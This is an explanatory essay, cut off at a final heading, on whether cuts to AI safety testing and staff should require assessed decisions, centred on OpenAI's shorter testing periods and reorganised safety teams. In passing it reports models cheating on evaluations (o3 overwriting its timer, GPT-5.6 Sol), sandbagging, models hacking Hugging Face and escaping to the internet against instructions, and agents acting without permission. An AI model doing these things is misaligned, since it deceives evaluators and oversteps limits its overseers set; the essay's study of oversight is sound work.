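# Whether cuts to AI safety testing and staffing should need an explicit, evaluated decision

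## What counts as a reduction, and what an evaluated decision is

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and employ people to find and fix faults. This work costs money and delays products, and companies sometimes cut it. They give testers less time, shrink or break up a safety team, or replace human reviewers with software, and they seldom publish an assessment of how the change affects safety. In the UK, a nuclear operator has to assess a cut of this kind before making it. Whether AI developers should have to do the same is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what counts as a cut and what counts as deciding to make one.

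### Between training and release

A developer first trains a model on a large body of text and other data, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. During training, engineers save copies of the unfinished model, called snapshots, and testers run safety evaluations on them. A *safety evaluation* is a structured test of whether a model can or will do something harmful, or whether its safeguards work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its routine in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document it published with that model in July 2026. It generally tests several snapshots and bases its final judgement on the version it plans to release, together with the trend across earlier snapshots. It also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses a harmful request may still be capable of fulfilling it.

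One of these evaluations consists of virology questions that include images. Experts who took it averaged 0.221, and Opus 5 scored 0.59. Answering questions about viruses is very different from growing one, so developers also use slower tests involving people. In *red-teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has brought in outsiders to do this since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much a model's help improves people's performance on a dangerous task or a harmless stand-in for one.

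OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for the most serious risks, divides testing between automated "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. Every model covered by the framework goes through the automated tests before release. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for a deep dive. The panel also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI has since said that it is rewriting these rules, which date from April 2025, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under the April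 2025 rules, the automated tests are compulsory and the deep dives are discretionary, so a shortage of time or staff is likely to reduce the deep dives first.

*Safety staff* are the people whose main work is to find, measure or reduce the harm a system may do. They design tests, interpret the results and build safeguards. They give an organisation *safety capability*, the ability to find and fix dangerous faults. In AI, "capability" usually refers to what a model can do, but a company's safety capability may shrink even as its models grow stronger.

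### Who does the testing

Developers do most safety testing themselves. Anthropic ran the majority of Opus 5's evaluations in-house, with some help from external testers, and it also hires crowd workers for adversarial testing. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes first-party testing, which the developer does itself, from second-party testing, which a contractor does for the developer, and third-party testing by independent people. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teamers' working lives, includes interviews with employees of outsourcing firms who attack other companies' systems for a fee.

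The best-known outside testers are two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research. These four have had comparatively deep access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that many other testers only send prompts through an ordinary interface, and that those who get access before launch rarely have more than a few weeks. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats this dependence as a limit on outside testing as a whole. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluators have never had access to a developer's live internal systems.

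That began to change in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes the early results. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", but not to its models' designs. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

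### The forms a reduction takes

A *reduction* is any fall in the staff, time, computing power, access or independence that an organisation gives to safety work, in absolute terms or relative to the work to be done. The term refers only to these inputs and not to results, so a company that drops a useless test has made a reduction even though it may have lost nothing.

- Fewer people: the US government's testing centre, now renamed CAISSI, has lost staff and has no permanent director, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.
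- Less time: *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites reports of developers demanding "razor-thin" turnaround from outside evaluators.
- Less computing power: a team that used to run its tests on eight snapshots runs them on two, because training has taken the processors.
- Less access: an outside tester who could study a model's internals last year sees only its answers this year.
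- Less independence: Google moved a 90-person responsibility team out of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into its global affairs department, a case from Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.
- A team dispersed among others: the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.
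- A constant team with more to do: twelve people who test three models one year and nine the next have a third of the time for each, though nobody has cut anything.

The last form is the easiest to miss because headcount and budget don't change. More capable models make it worse because testers have more to check. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged part of this pressure when it cited more frequent releases as a reason to rely on tests that scale.

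Some changes lower one input and raise another, so counting staff would not show whether they are reductions overall. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a single vice-president in July 2026. The merger may bring safety staff closer to the models while removing their separate reporting line to the company's leadership. Officials have also asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press they fear that findings will be altered or muted, while others expect the change to bring more prominence and perhaps more money.

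### Four ways a reduction can happen

Nobody need decide on a reduction for it to occur. Testers resign and their posts stay empty, or releases speed up while the team stays the same size. Change can come even to organisations that look static, as HSE, in *Why is organisational change an issue?*, reminds employers, for example through an ageing workforce. (HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.)

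An *explicit decision* is a recorded choice to make a reduction, with a named person responsible and stated reasons. It may be made without studying the consequences. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004), a guide for hazardous process plants, notes in its foreword that HSE had seen some companies cut staffing and reorganise operating teams without considering the possible harm to safety. An *evaluated decision* is an explicit decision made after a written assessment of its effect on safety and later checked against results. The assessment may stay inside the organisation, or competent outsiders may examine it.

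| How the reduction happens | What the record holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | No decision, at most some staffing figures | Testers leave one by one and nobody replaces them |
| Explicit decision without assessment | A choice, a name and reasons such as cost or speed | An executive halves the testing period to meet a launch date |
| Assessed decision kept internal | A written assessment that only the company holds | A safety committee studies a plan to merge two teams and files its findings |
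| Assessed decision checked by outsiders | An assessment that outsiders have examined | A regulator reads the assessment and agrees before the cut takes effect |

The two lower rows describe evaluated decisions only if somebody later compares the results with the forecast. The first three rows can look identical from outside, because a company that publishes nothing may have drifted into the cut, decided on a hunch, or made a careful assessment and kept it private. Placing a real case in one of those rows is therefore provisional unless documents or witnesses come to light.

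Real decisions also fall between the rows. For Opus 5, Anthropic held no expert red-teaming sessions on chemical and biological risks and ran no uplift trials. It published that choice and gave the reason that the model did not exceed the abilities of an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5. The evidence came partly from automated tests. Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 on some of them, but Anthropic relied on further evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this domain. The decision was explicit and reasoned, but readers can only argue with the assessment, not check it, so the case falls somewhere between the third and fourth rows.

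A large cut can also be made as a series of small ones. In *Organisational change* (2024), its guide for inspectors, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls this "salami slicing". Managers split a major change into minor ones and treat each separately, so that none attracts much scrutiny. ONR asks operators to review the sum of their changes at intervals, as well as each change by itself. Without such a review, a series of explicit decisions can add up to a large cut that nobody evaluated as a whole, just as drift can.

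### The parts of an evaluated decision

Industries with major hazards use a procedure called *management of change* (MoC) to assess changes for safety, approve them and review them. In 2003 HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards* reported that companies often analysed reorganisations less thoroughly than changes to plant. OpenAI's framework has a similar imbalance. Its examples of what triggers its tests are new models, new agents, unexpectedly capable updates and new conditions of use, and do not include the loss of half the testers.

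An evaluated decision has six parts, drawn from the ONR and HSE guides: a baseline, a prior assessment, independent challenge, a named approver, monitoring and a way to reverse the cut.

A *baseline* is a written statement of the staff, skills and resources that safety work needs. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* explains that UK nuclear operators use theirs to show that their organisation is adequate and to judge proposed changes. An organisation chart is not enough, because it records what a company has, which may already be too little. ONR tells inspectors to check that operators have not simply assumed that their existing structure is adequate. For an AI developer, the baseline might state how many hours of expert red-teaming a new model needs and how many staff can design a biology test.

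The prior assessment covers the risks of both the new arrangement and the transition to it. HSE recommends mapping, in which assessors list what each person does, including duties outside the job description, and check that every task has an owner after the change. They then work through how the new arrangement would handle foreseeable emergencies. ONR wants operators to grade a change by the damage it could do if badly conceived or executed, before giving any credit for planned precautions. An AI developer changing a test procedure could also run experiments. In a *parallel run*, testers apply the old and new procedures to the same system and compare the results. The developer could also plant known flaws, called *seeded faults*, in a system to measure how often testers find them.

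*Independent challenge* is review of the proposal by competent people, inside or outside the organisation, who do not gain from its approval. HSE argues for it on the grounds that managers find it hard to be objective during a reorganisation, because they like their plan, have a budget to meet or are overworked.

A named person approves the change by signing before it happens. For more serious changes, ONR expects the approver to understand the implications fully. It also warns against assuming that people who run the procedure are competent because they are senior.

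Monitoring relies mainly on *leading indicators*, measures that can worsen before an accident happens. Heavy industry usually tracks overtime and maintenance backlogs. An AI developer might count the models waiting to be tested or the test results nobody has read. HSE advises starting the measurements before the change, to provide a baseline, and reviewing again as late as six months to a year afterwards, because the effects can be slow to appear. A year is less suitable for an AI developer than for a refinery, because the developer may have released several models by then.

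Last, the organisation keeps the ability to reverse the reduction. ONR suggests that where the potential consequences are high, an operator may need to retain for a time the capability to reverse a change. A company can easily restore a lost week of testing at the next release, but if it breaks up a team, it loses unwritten working knowledge that rehiring may not bring back.

An evaluated decision can take anything from a single page to many months of work, because operators match the paperwork to the category of change. ONR's guide illustrates four categories. A significant cut to a safety team falls in the second most serious, a small cut to a team in the third, and changes of negligible effect in the fourth.

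### Two questions about any cut

The first question about a reduction is whether it lowered safety, and the second is whether anyone was in a position to know. The answers can differ. A manager who drops a worthless test on a hunch does no harm but has no grounds for believing the test was worthless, and a careful assessment can turn out wrong. The first question is harder because answering it requires estimating what the departed testers or the lost weeks of testing would have found. A period without known problems after the cut is weak evidence when serious faults are rare. Documents and testimony can often answer the second question by showing whether a baseline existed, whether anyone took measurements before the cut, and whether the reviewers had enough access to judge the change and enough independence to object.

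## OpenAI's shorter testing periods

Outside testers had about six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI launched it in March 2023. The Financial Times (2023) reported that one of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He then connected the model to plug-ins that supplied scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found somewhere to have the compound made. OpenAI used the findings to block such answers before the wider release. Two years later, the same newspaper reported that testers had only days with OpenAI's newest models.

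### What the testers said and what they could see

Testing time had fallen well before that report. When OpenAI prepared GPT-4o for launch in May 2024, its safety staff had about a week to run a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which summarises a Washington Post article. Three people familiar with the matter said the staff felt pressure to meet a date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began. A spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners. A member of its preparedness team said the staff had completed every test, but on a compressed timetable that was "just not the best way to do it". Early in 2025, METR received a version of GPT-4.5 earlier than the one released, a week before the release, according to a copy of METR's own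 page on Longterm Wiki.

Eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, in a report published on 11 April 2025, that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their evaluations, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI was about to release o3, a model designed to reason at length before it answers, and some testers expected to have less than a week with it. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites someone who knew the GPT-4 tests as saying that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in. If that is right, a test lasting a few days would have missed them, unless the newer methods find things much faster.

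The sources were in a good position to know how long they had and which tests they had dropped, but less so to judge what the whole programme found. Someone who spends four days questioning a model doesn't see the results of the automated tests the company runs at the same time. Even insiders may see little. A former employee told the AI newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what the company had promised and whether it had kept those promises. So the testimony is good evidence that testing time fell, but weaker evidence that OpenAI missed faults as a result.

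Comparing months with days also exaggerates the fall somewhat, because it sets the longest testing period for GPT-4 against the shortest for o3. METR spent three weeks on o3 before its release, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI gave some groups access earlier than others. Three weeks is still about an eighth of the six months for GPT-4.

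### The case for shorter tests

OpenAI made a serious argument in its replies. It said that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the snapshots, or checkpoints, it tested were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which reserves expert "deep dives" for the cases that seem to need them.

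Automation is the most persuasive part of it. Much of safety testing consists of sending a model similar requests repeatedly and checking the answers. OpenAI's system card for o3 describes tests in which a program called an autograder checks whether each answer breaks company policy, so no person has to read them all. Running many tests is important when a fault is rare. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1 to 2% of test cases, including one in which it overwrote the clock that timed its work. At that rate, 300 automated runs would produce about three to six examples, whereas a person who tried thirty tasks by hand would more likely than not see none.

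But a fixed set of questions only catches faults that its designers thought to look for. White's result depended on his idea of attaching a directory of manufacturers to the model, and an automated test without plug-ins would have missed it. If OpenAI still has the version of GPT-4 that testers received in 2022, it could check how much this matters by running today's automated tests on it for a week and counting how many of the old team's discoveries turn up. It could also check the old records for the date of each discovery. If nearly all the serious ones came in the first two weeks, the remaining months added little.

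In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR published related figures for an AI monitor it used to search test records for cheating. The monitor had caught 95% of a collection of known cases from other models and 79% of artificial examples of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. It flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and human reviewers confirmed 14. These figures cover only one step in an evaluation, but they show how well that automated step works and which faults it tends to miss. The press accounts of OpenAI's reply in 2025 include no similar figures and no comparison between the long tests and the short ones.

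Later experience supports both sides. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits automated review of GPT-5's reasoning with exposing many cases of cheating. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI found many of the faults it disclosed in GPT-5.6 in 2026 through "deployment simulation", a newer method that draws on samples of actual use. But automation worked less well in the investigation that began after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had two days on site at first and six in all. They had so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents. This let them cover more in the six days, but they considered the agents'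 judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers and could not measure how much the quality of the work suffered. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details.

Testing an earlier checkpoint also saves time. Training usually ends with a series of small adjustments, and if testers wait for the last of them, the company must either delay the launch or rush the tests. A model that can't help a novice grow a virus is unlikely to gain that ability in a few more weeks of small adjustments. OpenAI disclosed the practice in the system card for o3-mini, which lists a "near-final checkpoint" among the versions tested and says the released model's exact scores may vary. A former member of its technical staff nevertheless called it bad practice to release a model other than the one tested. A company can address this concern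 by repeating a sample of the most important tests on the final version and publishing the differences. The sample needs to include tests of the safeguards, because late adjustments can change how readily a model refuses requests even when they don't change its abilities.

METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows what can go wrong. OpenAI supplied one checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it told METR to treat the second as final, but the next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR did give two long programming tasks to both an early checkpoint and the later model, but they failed every attempt, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a difference.

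The remaining argument is that effort should go where the risk is greatest. A minor update to a familiar model doesn't need months of expert attention, and the hours saved can go to a model with new abilities. METR reasoned similarly about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it concluded was a small, low-risk step beyond GPT-5. It based this partly on the model's *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that a model completes half the time. The time horizon had risen only from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 2 hours 40 minutes.

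Under this principle, OpenAI's most capable models in 2025 should have had the most thorough tests, but the Financial Times' sources described the reverse. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," said one person familiar with the o3 tests. The clearest example is *fine-tuning*, extra training on chosen material, which testers use to find out what a determined misuser might get from a model. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but according to The Decoder it had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o on a biological task and none for anything newer. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping this commitment. OpenAI answered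 that no standard requirement for fine-tuning existed and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. That may be a fair defence of its methods, but it doesn't explain why the weaker model got the harder test. OpenAI could check whether it targets its testing well by giving full expert tests to a few randomly chosen models that it had judged low-risk. If the experts kept finding nothing new, those risk judgments would deserve more trust.

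### Time, access and untested questions

By July 2026 the complaint had spread beyond OpenAI. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers said they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article described leading AI developers in general and did not say which ones had shortened their testing periods. Its sources work in the testing business, and some would gain from longer or better-paid access. They also have a reason to keep quiet. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side."

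The evaluators' own reports are more measured, and more useful because they list what the evaluations left out. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. It did not assess the model's alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend), how much the model could help someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon, or how persuasive it is. METR also left out most forms of sabotage by a model inside the company that built it, since a convincing study might require much closer work with the developer. It read the model's reasoning in only 81 transcripts. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it did not independently verify, such as that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities.

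A longer test would have filled some of these gaps, but not all. The best example is METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without safeguards, and access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR (2026) still could not measure the model's time horizon reliably, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not blame a shortage of time, and it needed better tasks, since another month with the same ones would probably have produced more of the same cheating. METR also focused more on the model's capabilities than on its alignment, and wrote that checking whether future models had merely learned to evade monitoring would require deep access to internal systems.

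OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve both METR reports. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

Limited access can reduce how much testing gets done even when the testing period stays the same length. Outside testers usually reach an unreleased model through an API, a connection that lets their programs send it requests, and developers limit how much text can pass through it per minute. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection and soon reach the limit. In its tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed each run up to 32 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so its 385 longer runs could have used about 12.3 billion. At an illustrative limit of 2 million tokens a minute, one tester with sole use of the connection would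 need a little over four days for those runs. If four groups shared it equally, each would need about seventeen days for the same amount of testing, which is more than a two-week testing period allows.

The testers can respond by running fewer attempts or cutting each one short. For this model a shorter limit would have done little harm, because METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. At that limit, even a quarter share of the connection would have been enough to finish all the runs in under three days. But testers find out whether a lower limit is enough by trying a higher one first. If a model keeps improving as it works longer, the shorter test would underestimate its abilities, and testers couldn't tell this from the results.

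Costs have a similar effect. When every new model scores highly on a set of cybersecurity problems, the problems no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one, and someone has to write harder ones. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients wanted a version in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws in a market where he says North Korea and Russia also bid. Each would cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. A tester without that money may learn almost nothing from the old problems, however long the testing period is.

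### Testing before the final weeks

Many evaluators have come to doubt the assumption behind all of this, that the weeks before release are the ones that matter. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with cars and toys, for which a test before sale makes sense because the main danger is to the customer. Developers use their most advanced models in-house first, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out, and a model can do harm there before any customer sees it. An employee might misuse a version without safeguards, a thief might copy the model, or the model might sabotage the research it is helping with.

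Two incidents in July 2026 involved OpenAI models that the public never had access to. In one, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. In the other, a different unreleased model got onto the internet against instructions and posted its test results publicly, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. A longer final test of the product would have come too late to prevent either incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, concluded that public release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm".

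In early 2026, METR tried an alternative by assessing four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, over a set period that wasn't tied to any launch. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started to run small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this approach as much more promising for risks from misaligned models than testing one model at its launch. One weakness is that any company could have withdrawn silently partway through.

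A long final test also has a safety downside. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that when the public gets models much later than the companies do, society has less chance to understand what is coming, and safety researchers outside the companies have to work with worse models. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was a compromise. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners, and it said it would keep testing during that preview. At the general launch in July 2026, OpenAI said the models had been through its "most extensive evaluation period yet", which could equally mean the most tests or the most weeks of testing.

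A shorter final testing period need not be a loss if the work has moved to an earlier stage. A company could show whether it has by publishing the hours of testing at each stage before and after the change. The people who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 described an overall cut in time and resources. OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis toward earlier stages. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, and its first embedded assessors are to study models during training and internal use. Earlier tests can't replace every late one, though, because the final safeguards exist only near the end, and release exposes them to millions of people, some of whom will try hard to break them.

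### How OpenAI made the change

The GPT-4o launch best fits the table's second row, an explicit decision without assessment. Leaders set a launch date, and staff compressed the tests to finish before it. The preparedness team's representative said only afterwards that OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

The shorter periods of 2025 are harder to classify. OpenAI gave reasons for them and then published a framework that made automated tests the norm, so they were not simply drift. But a general defence of fast testing is not a recorded decision to cut a particular period, and the press accounts name nobody who approved one. The case belongs in the third row if OpenAI compared the old tests with the new ones without publishing the results, and in the second if it trusted that automation would make up the difference. For now it belongs somewhere between the two, and a written comparison dated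 before the cut would show which row is right. The shrinking periods that Axios described in 2026 could be at least partly drift, if releases sped up faster than the outside testing organisations grew.

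## OpenAI's reorganised safety teams

OpenAI also reorganised its safety staff while its testing periods were getting shorter. Between May 2024 and February 2026, it closed three teams that dealt with the risks of more advanced AI. The Financial Times reported that it closed a fourth, the Preparedness team, in July 2026, but OpenAI denies this. Reorganisations are harder to judge than shorter tests because people who move to other teams may carry on with the same work, do it better, or gradually stop doing it.

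### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, led jointly by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people before anyone built them. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, later called this "not a trivial commitment" for a company whose main expense is computing power.

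Lawfare describes the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, which is more generous than the original wording. The original promised a fifth of a fixed amount, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while safety research's share of the total shrank every time the company bought more processors. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled each year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have equalled a tenth of the total in 2024 and a fortieth in 2026. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said his team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Records of the processor hours that the team requested and received would show whether OpenAI broke the pledge or Leike wanted more than it covered.

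William Saunders resigned from the team in February 2024, and in April OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Both heads of the team then left in the same week. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike had said publicly that safety had lost out to new products. On 17 May OpenAI said it was closing the team and "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts".

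That plan depended on the researchers staying. Ten people, excluding administrative and communications staff, had contributed to a December 2023 post about the team's research grants, and Transformer found that only three of them were still at OpenAI in May. In August, Fortune (2024) listed eight safety researchers who had left, including Collin Burns, one of those three, and the co-founder John Schulman. Ten people is a small sample, and not all of them belonged to the team. Still, much of the expertise that OpenAI meant to integrate had left within months.

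It isn't clear how much of this loss the closure caused. Some of the researchers had already left, and the team would have needed two new leaders anyway. So OpenAI's decision partly confirmed a loss that had happened without anyone deciding on it. But it also meant that no team was left to claim the promised computing power.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, and Miles Brundage, its senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned after more than six years, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people. Brundage used "readiness" to mean, roughly, being able to develop, release and govern such systems safely, and he thought that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready.

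The loss of a team that advises on whether a company is prepared for its own products is easy to overlook because it creates no backlog. By contrast, if the company moves its biology testers, untested models may build up and somebody will probably notice. A baseline for an advisory team would have to list the questions it answers and the decisions that depend on the answers, so that managers could see which questions nobody was responsible for any more.

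In February 2026 the newsletter Memorandum cited a report in the technology publication Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Memorandum grouped the closure with several departures from the same week as a "safety brain drain", but these had quite different causes. One OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's plans for advertising, and a vice-president lost her job after disagreements about an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. A count of departures that includes such cases is weak evidence of whether anyone is still checking models for catastrophic risks.

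### The Preparedness dispute

The Preparedness team checked for those risks by assessing whether OpenAI's models could cause severe harm, for example by escaping control or helping someone make a biological weapon. It also designed countermeasures. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned its subject areas to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining process" before it sells shares to the public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business.

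An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) shows that the company gave the same statement to at least two outlets. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin had repeated the story without first asking OpenAI for comment. She added the denial and acknowledged that she should have asked.

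The two sides disagree less than their statements suggest. Both say that different people now lead the work on different risks, and OpenAI doesn't dispute that those people work in existing teams. They disagree about whether the specialists still form a team. Both could be partly right if, for example, each specialist works in a research group but also reports to Jain.

No job losses have been reported either. Engadget refers to "staff cuts", but Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that he had joined from Anthropic only in February and would now concentrate on self-improving AI. Still, safety work can shrink without anyone leaving. A specialist who spent five days a week on catastrophic risks in June and two in September would be doing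 60% less of that work. Timesheets or project records could show whether this has happened, which matters more than whether the group still has a name.

The change came in the same month that Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, was leaving during the merger of safety and research, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. OpenAI was also dealing with its models' attack on Hugging Face. It might have managed each change by itself, but a new head of safety who has to learn the job while her specialists are being reassigned may miss problems that her predecessor would have recognised.

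OpenAI appears to have published no safety assessment of any of the four changes. It gave reasons for closing Superalignment and reorganising Preparedness, so those decisions were explicit, but "streamlining" concerns efficiency rather than safety. OpenAI may have studied the effect on safety privately.

When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions on safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring. If splitting up the Preparedness team was a safety decision, a coming share sale could not justify it. OpenAI could answer that the split was ordinary management and never a matter for the directors. A rule defining which reorganisations count as safety decisions would settle whether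 the requirement applied.

### What dispersal costs and what it gains

If a company splits a team of twelve specialists evenly among groups working on biology, cybersecurity and self-improving AI, it still employs all twelve, but nobody has the job of looking at all the risks together. The attack on Hugging Face took both hacking skill and a readiness to go beyond the assigned test. Someone has to assess the two together, because a cybersecurity group might judge the skill tolerable in a model that stays within its assigned tasks, while another group might judge that readiness tolerable in a model that can't do much damage.

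Splitting up a central safety team also makes it harder to reassign people quickly. If a new model is suddenly much better at biology, the head of a central team can assign ten of the team's twelve people to work on it that afternoon. After the split, that head has to persuade two other managers to lend their staff, and those managers may have their own launch deadlines to meet. Specialists may also be less free to object, because one who thinks a model is unsafe may have to say so about a project that her boss's bonus depends on. Reporting to the head of safety helps, provided that the head of safety also decides her pay and priorities.

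The groups' testing methods may also diverge. Testers have to decide how hard to try to get a model to do something before concluding that it can't, and what score counts as dangerous. If each group decides this alone, a "high" risk in biology may come to mean something quite different from a "high" risk in cybersecurity.

However, specialists who sit with the engineers hear about a new model earlier and can test it while it is still easy to change. They can often fix a fault themselves, whereas a central team has to write a report and rely on another department to act on it. Separate teams can also easily be left short of resources. Superalignment had its own name, two well-known heads and a public pledge of computing power, but Leike said it still couldn't get enough. OpenAI's 2024 argument for integration therefore had some merit.

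Seeded faults could show which effect is larger. Suppose testers plant 40 faults in a model, 20 involving a single kind of risk and 20 that appear only when somebody combines two. The central team finds 14 of the first sort and 13 of the second. A year later, the dispersed specialists find 17 and 4 in a fresh set of similar faults. The total falls only from 27 to 21 because the two halves moved in opposite directions. The rise from 14 to 17 could easily be luck, but the fall from 13 to 4 probably isn't. A company with these invented results might keep its specialists where they are and appoint three or four people to look for faults across subjects. It should also record how long faults take to fix, since dispersal ought to help most with that.

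Ideally a company would do this as a parallel run before disbanding the central team. OpenAI could still approximate this by reuniting the former team for a few weeks, as long as its members haven't left.

### Robinson's resignation

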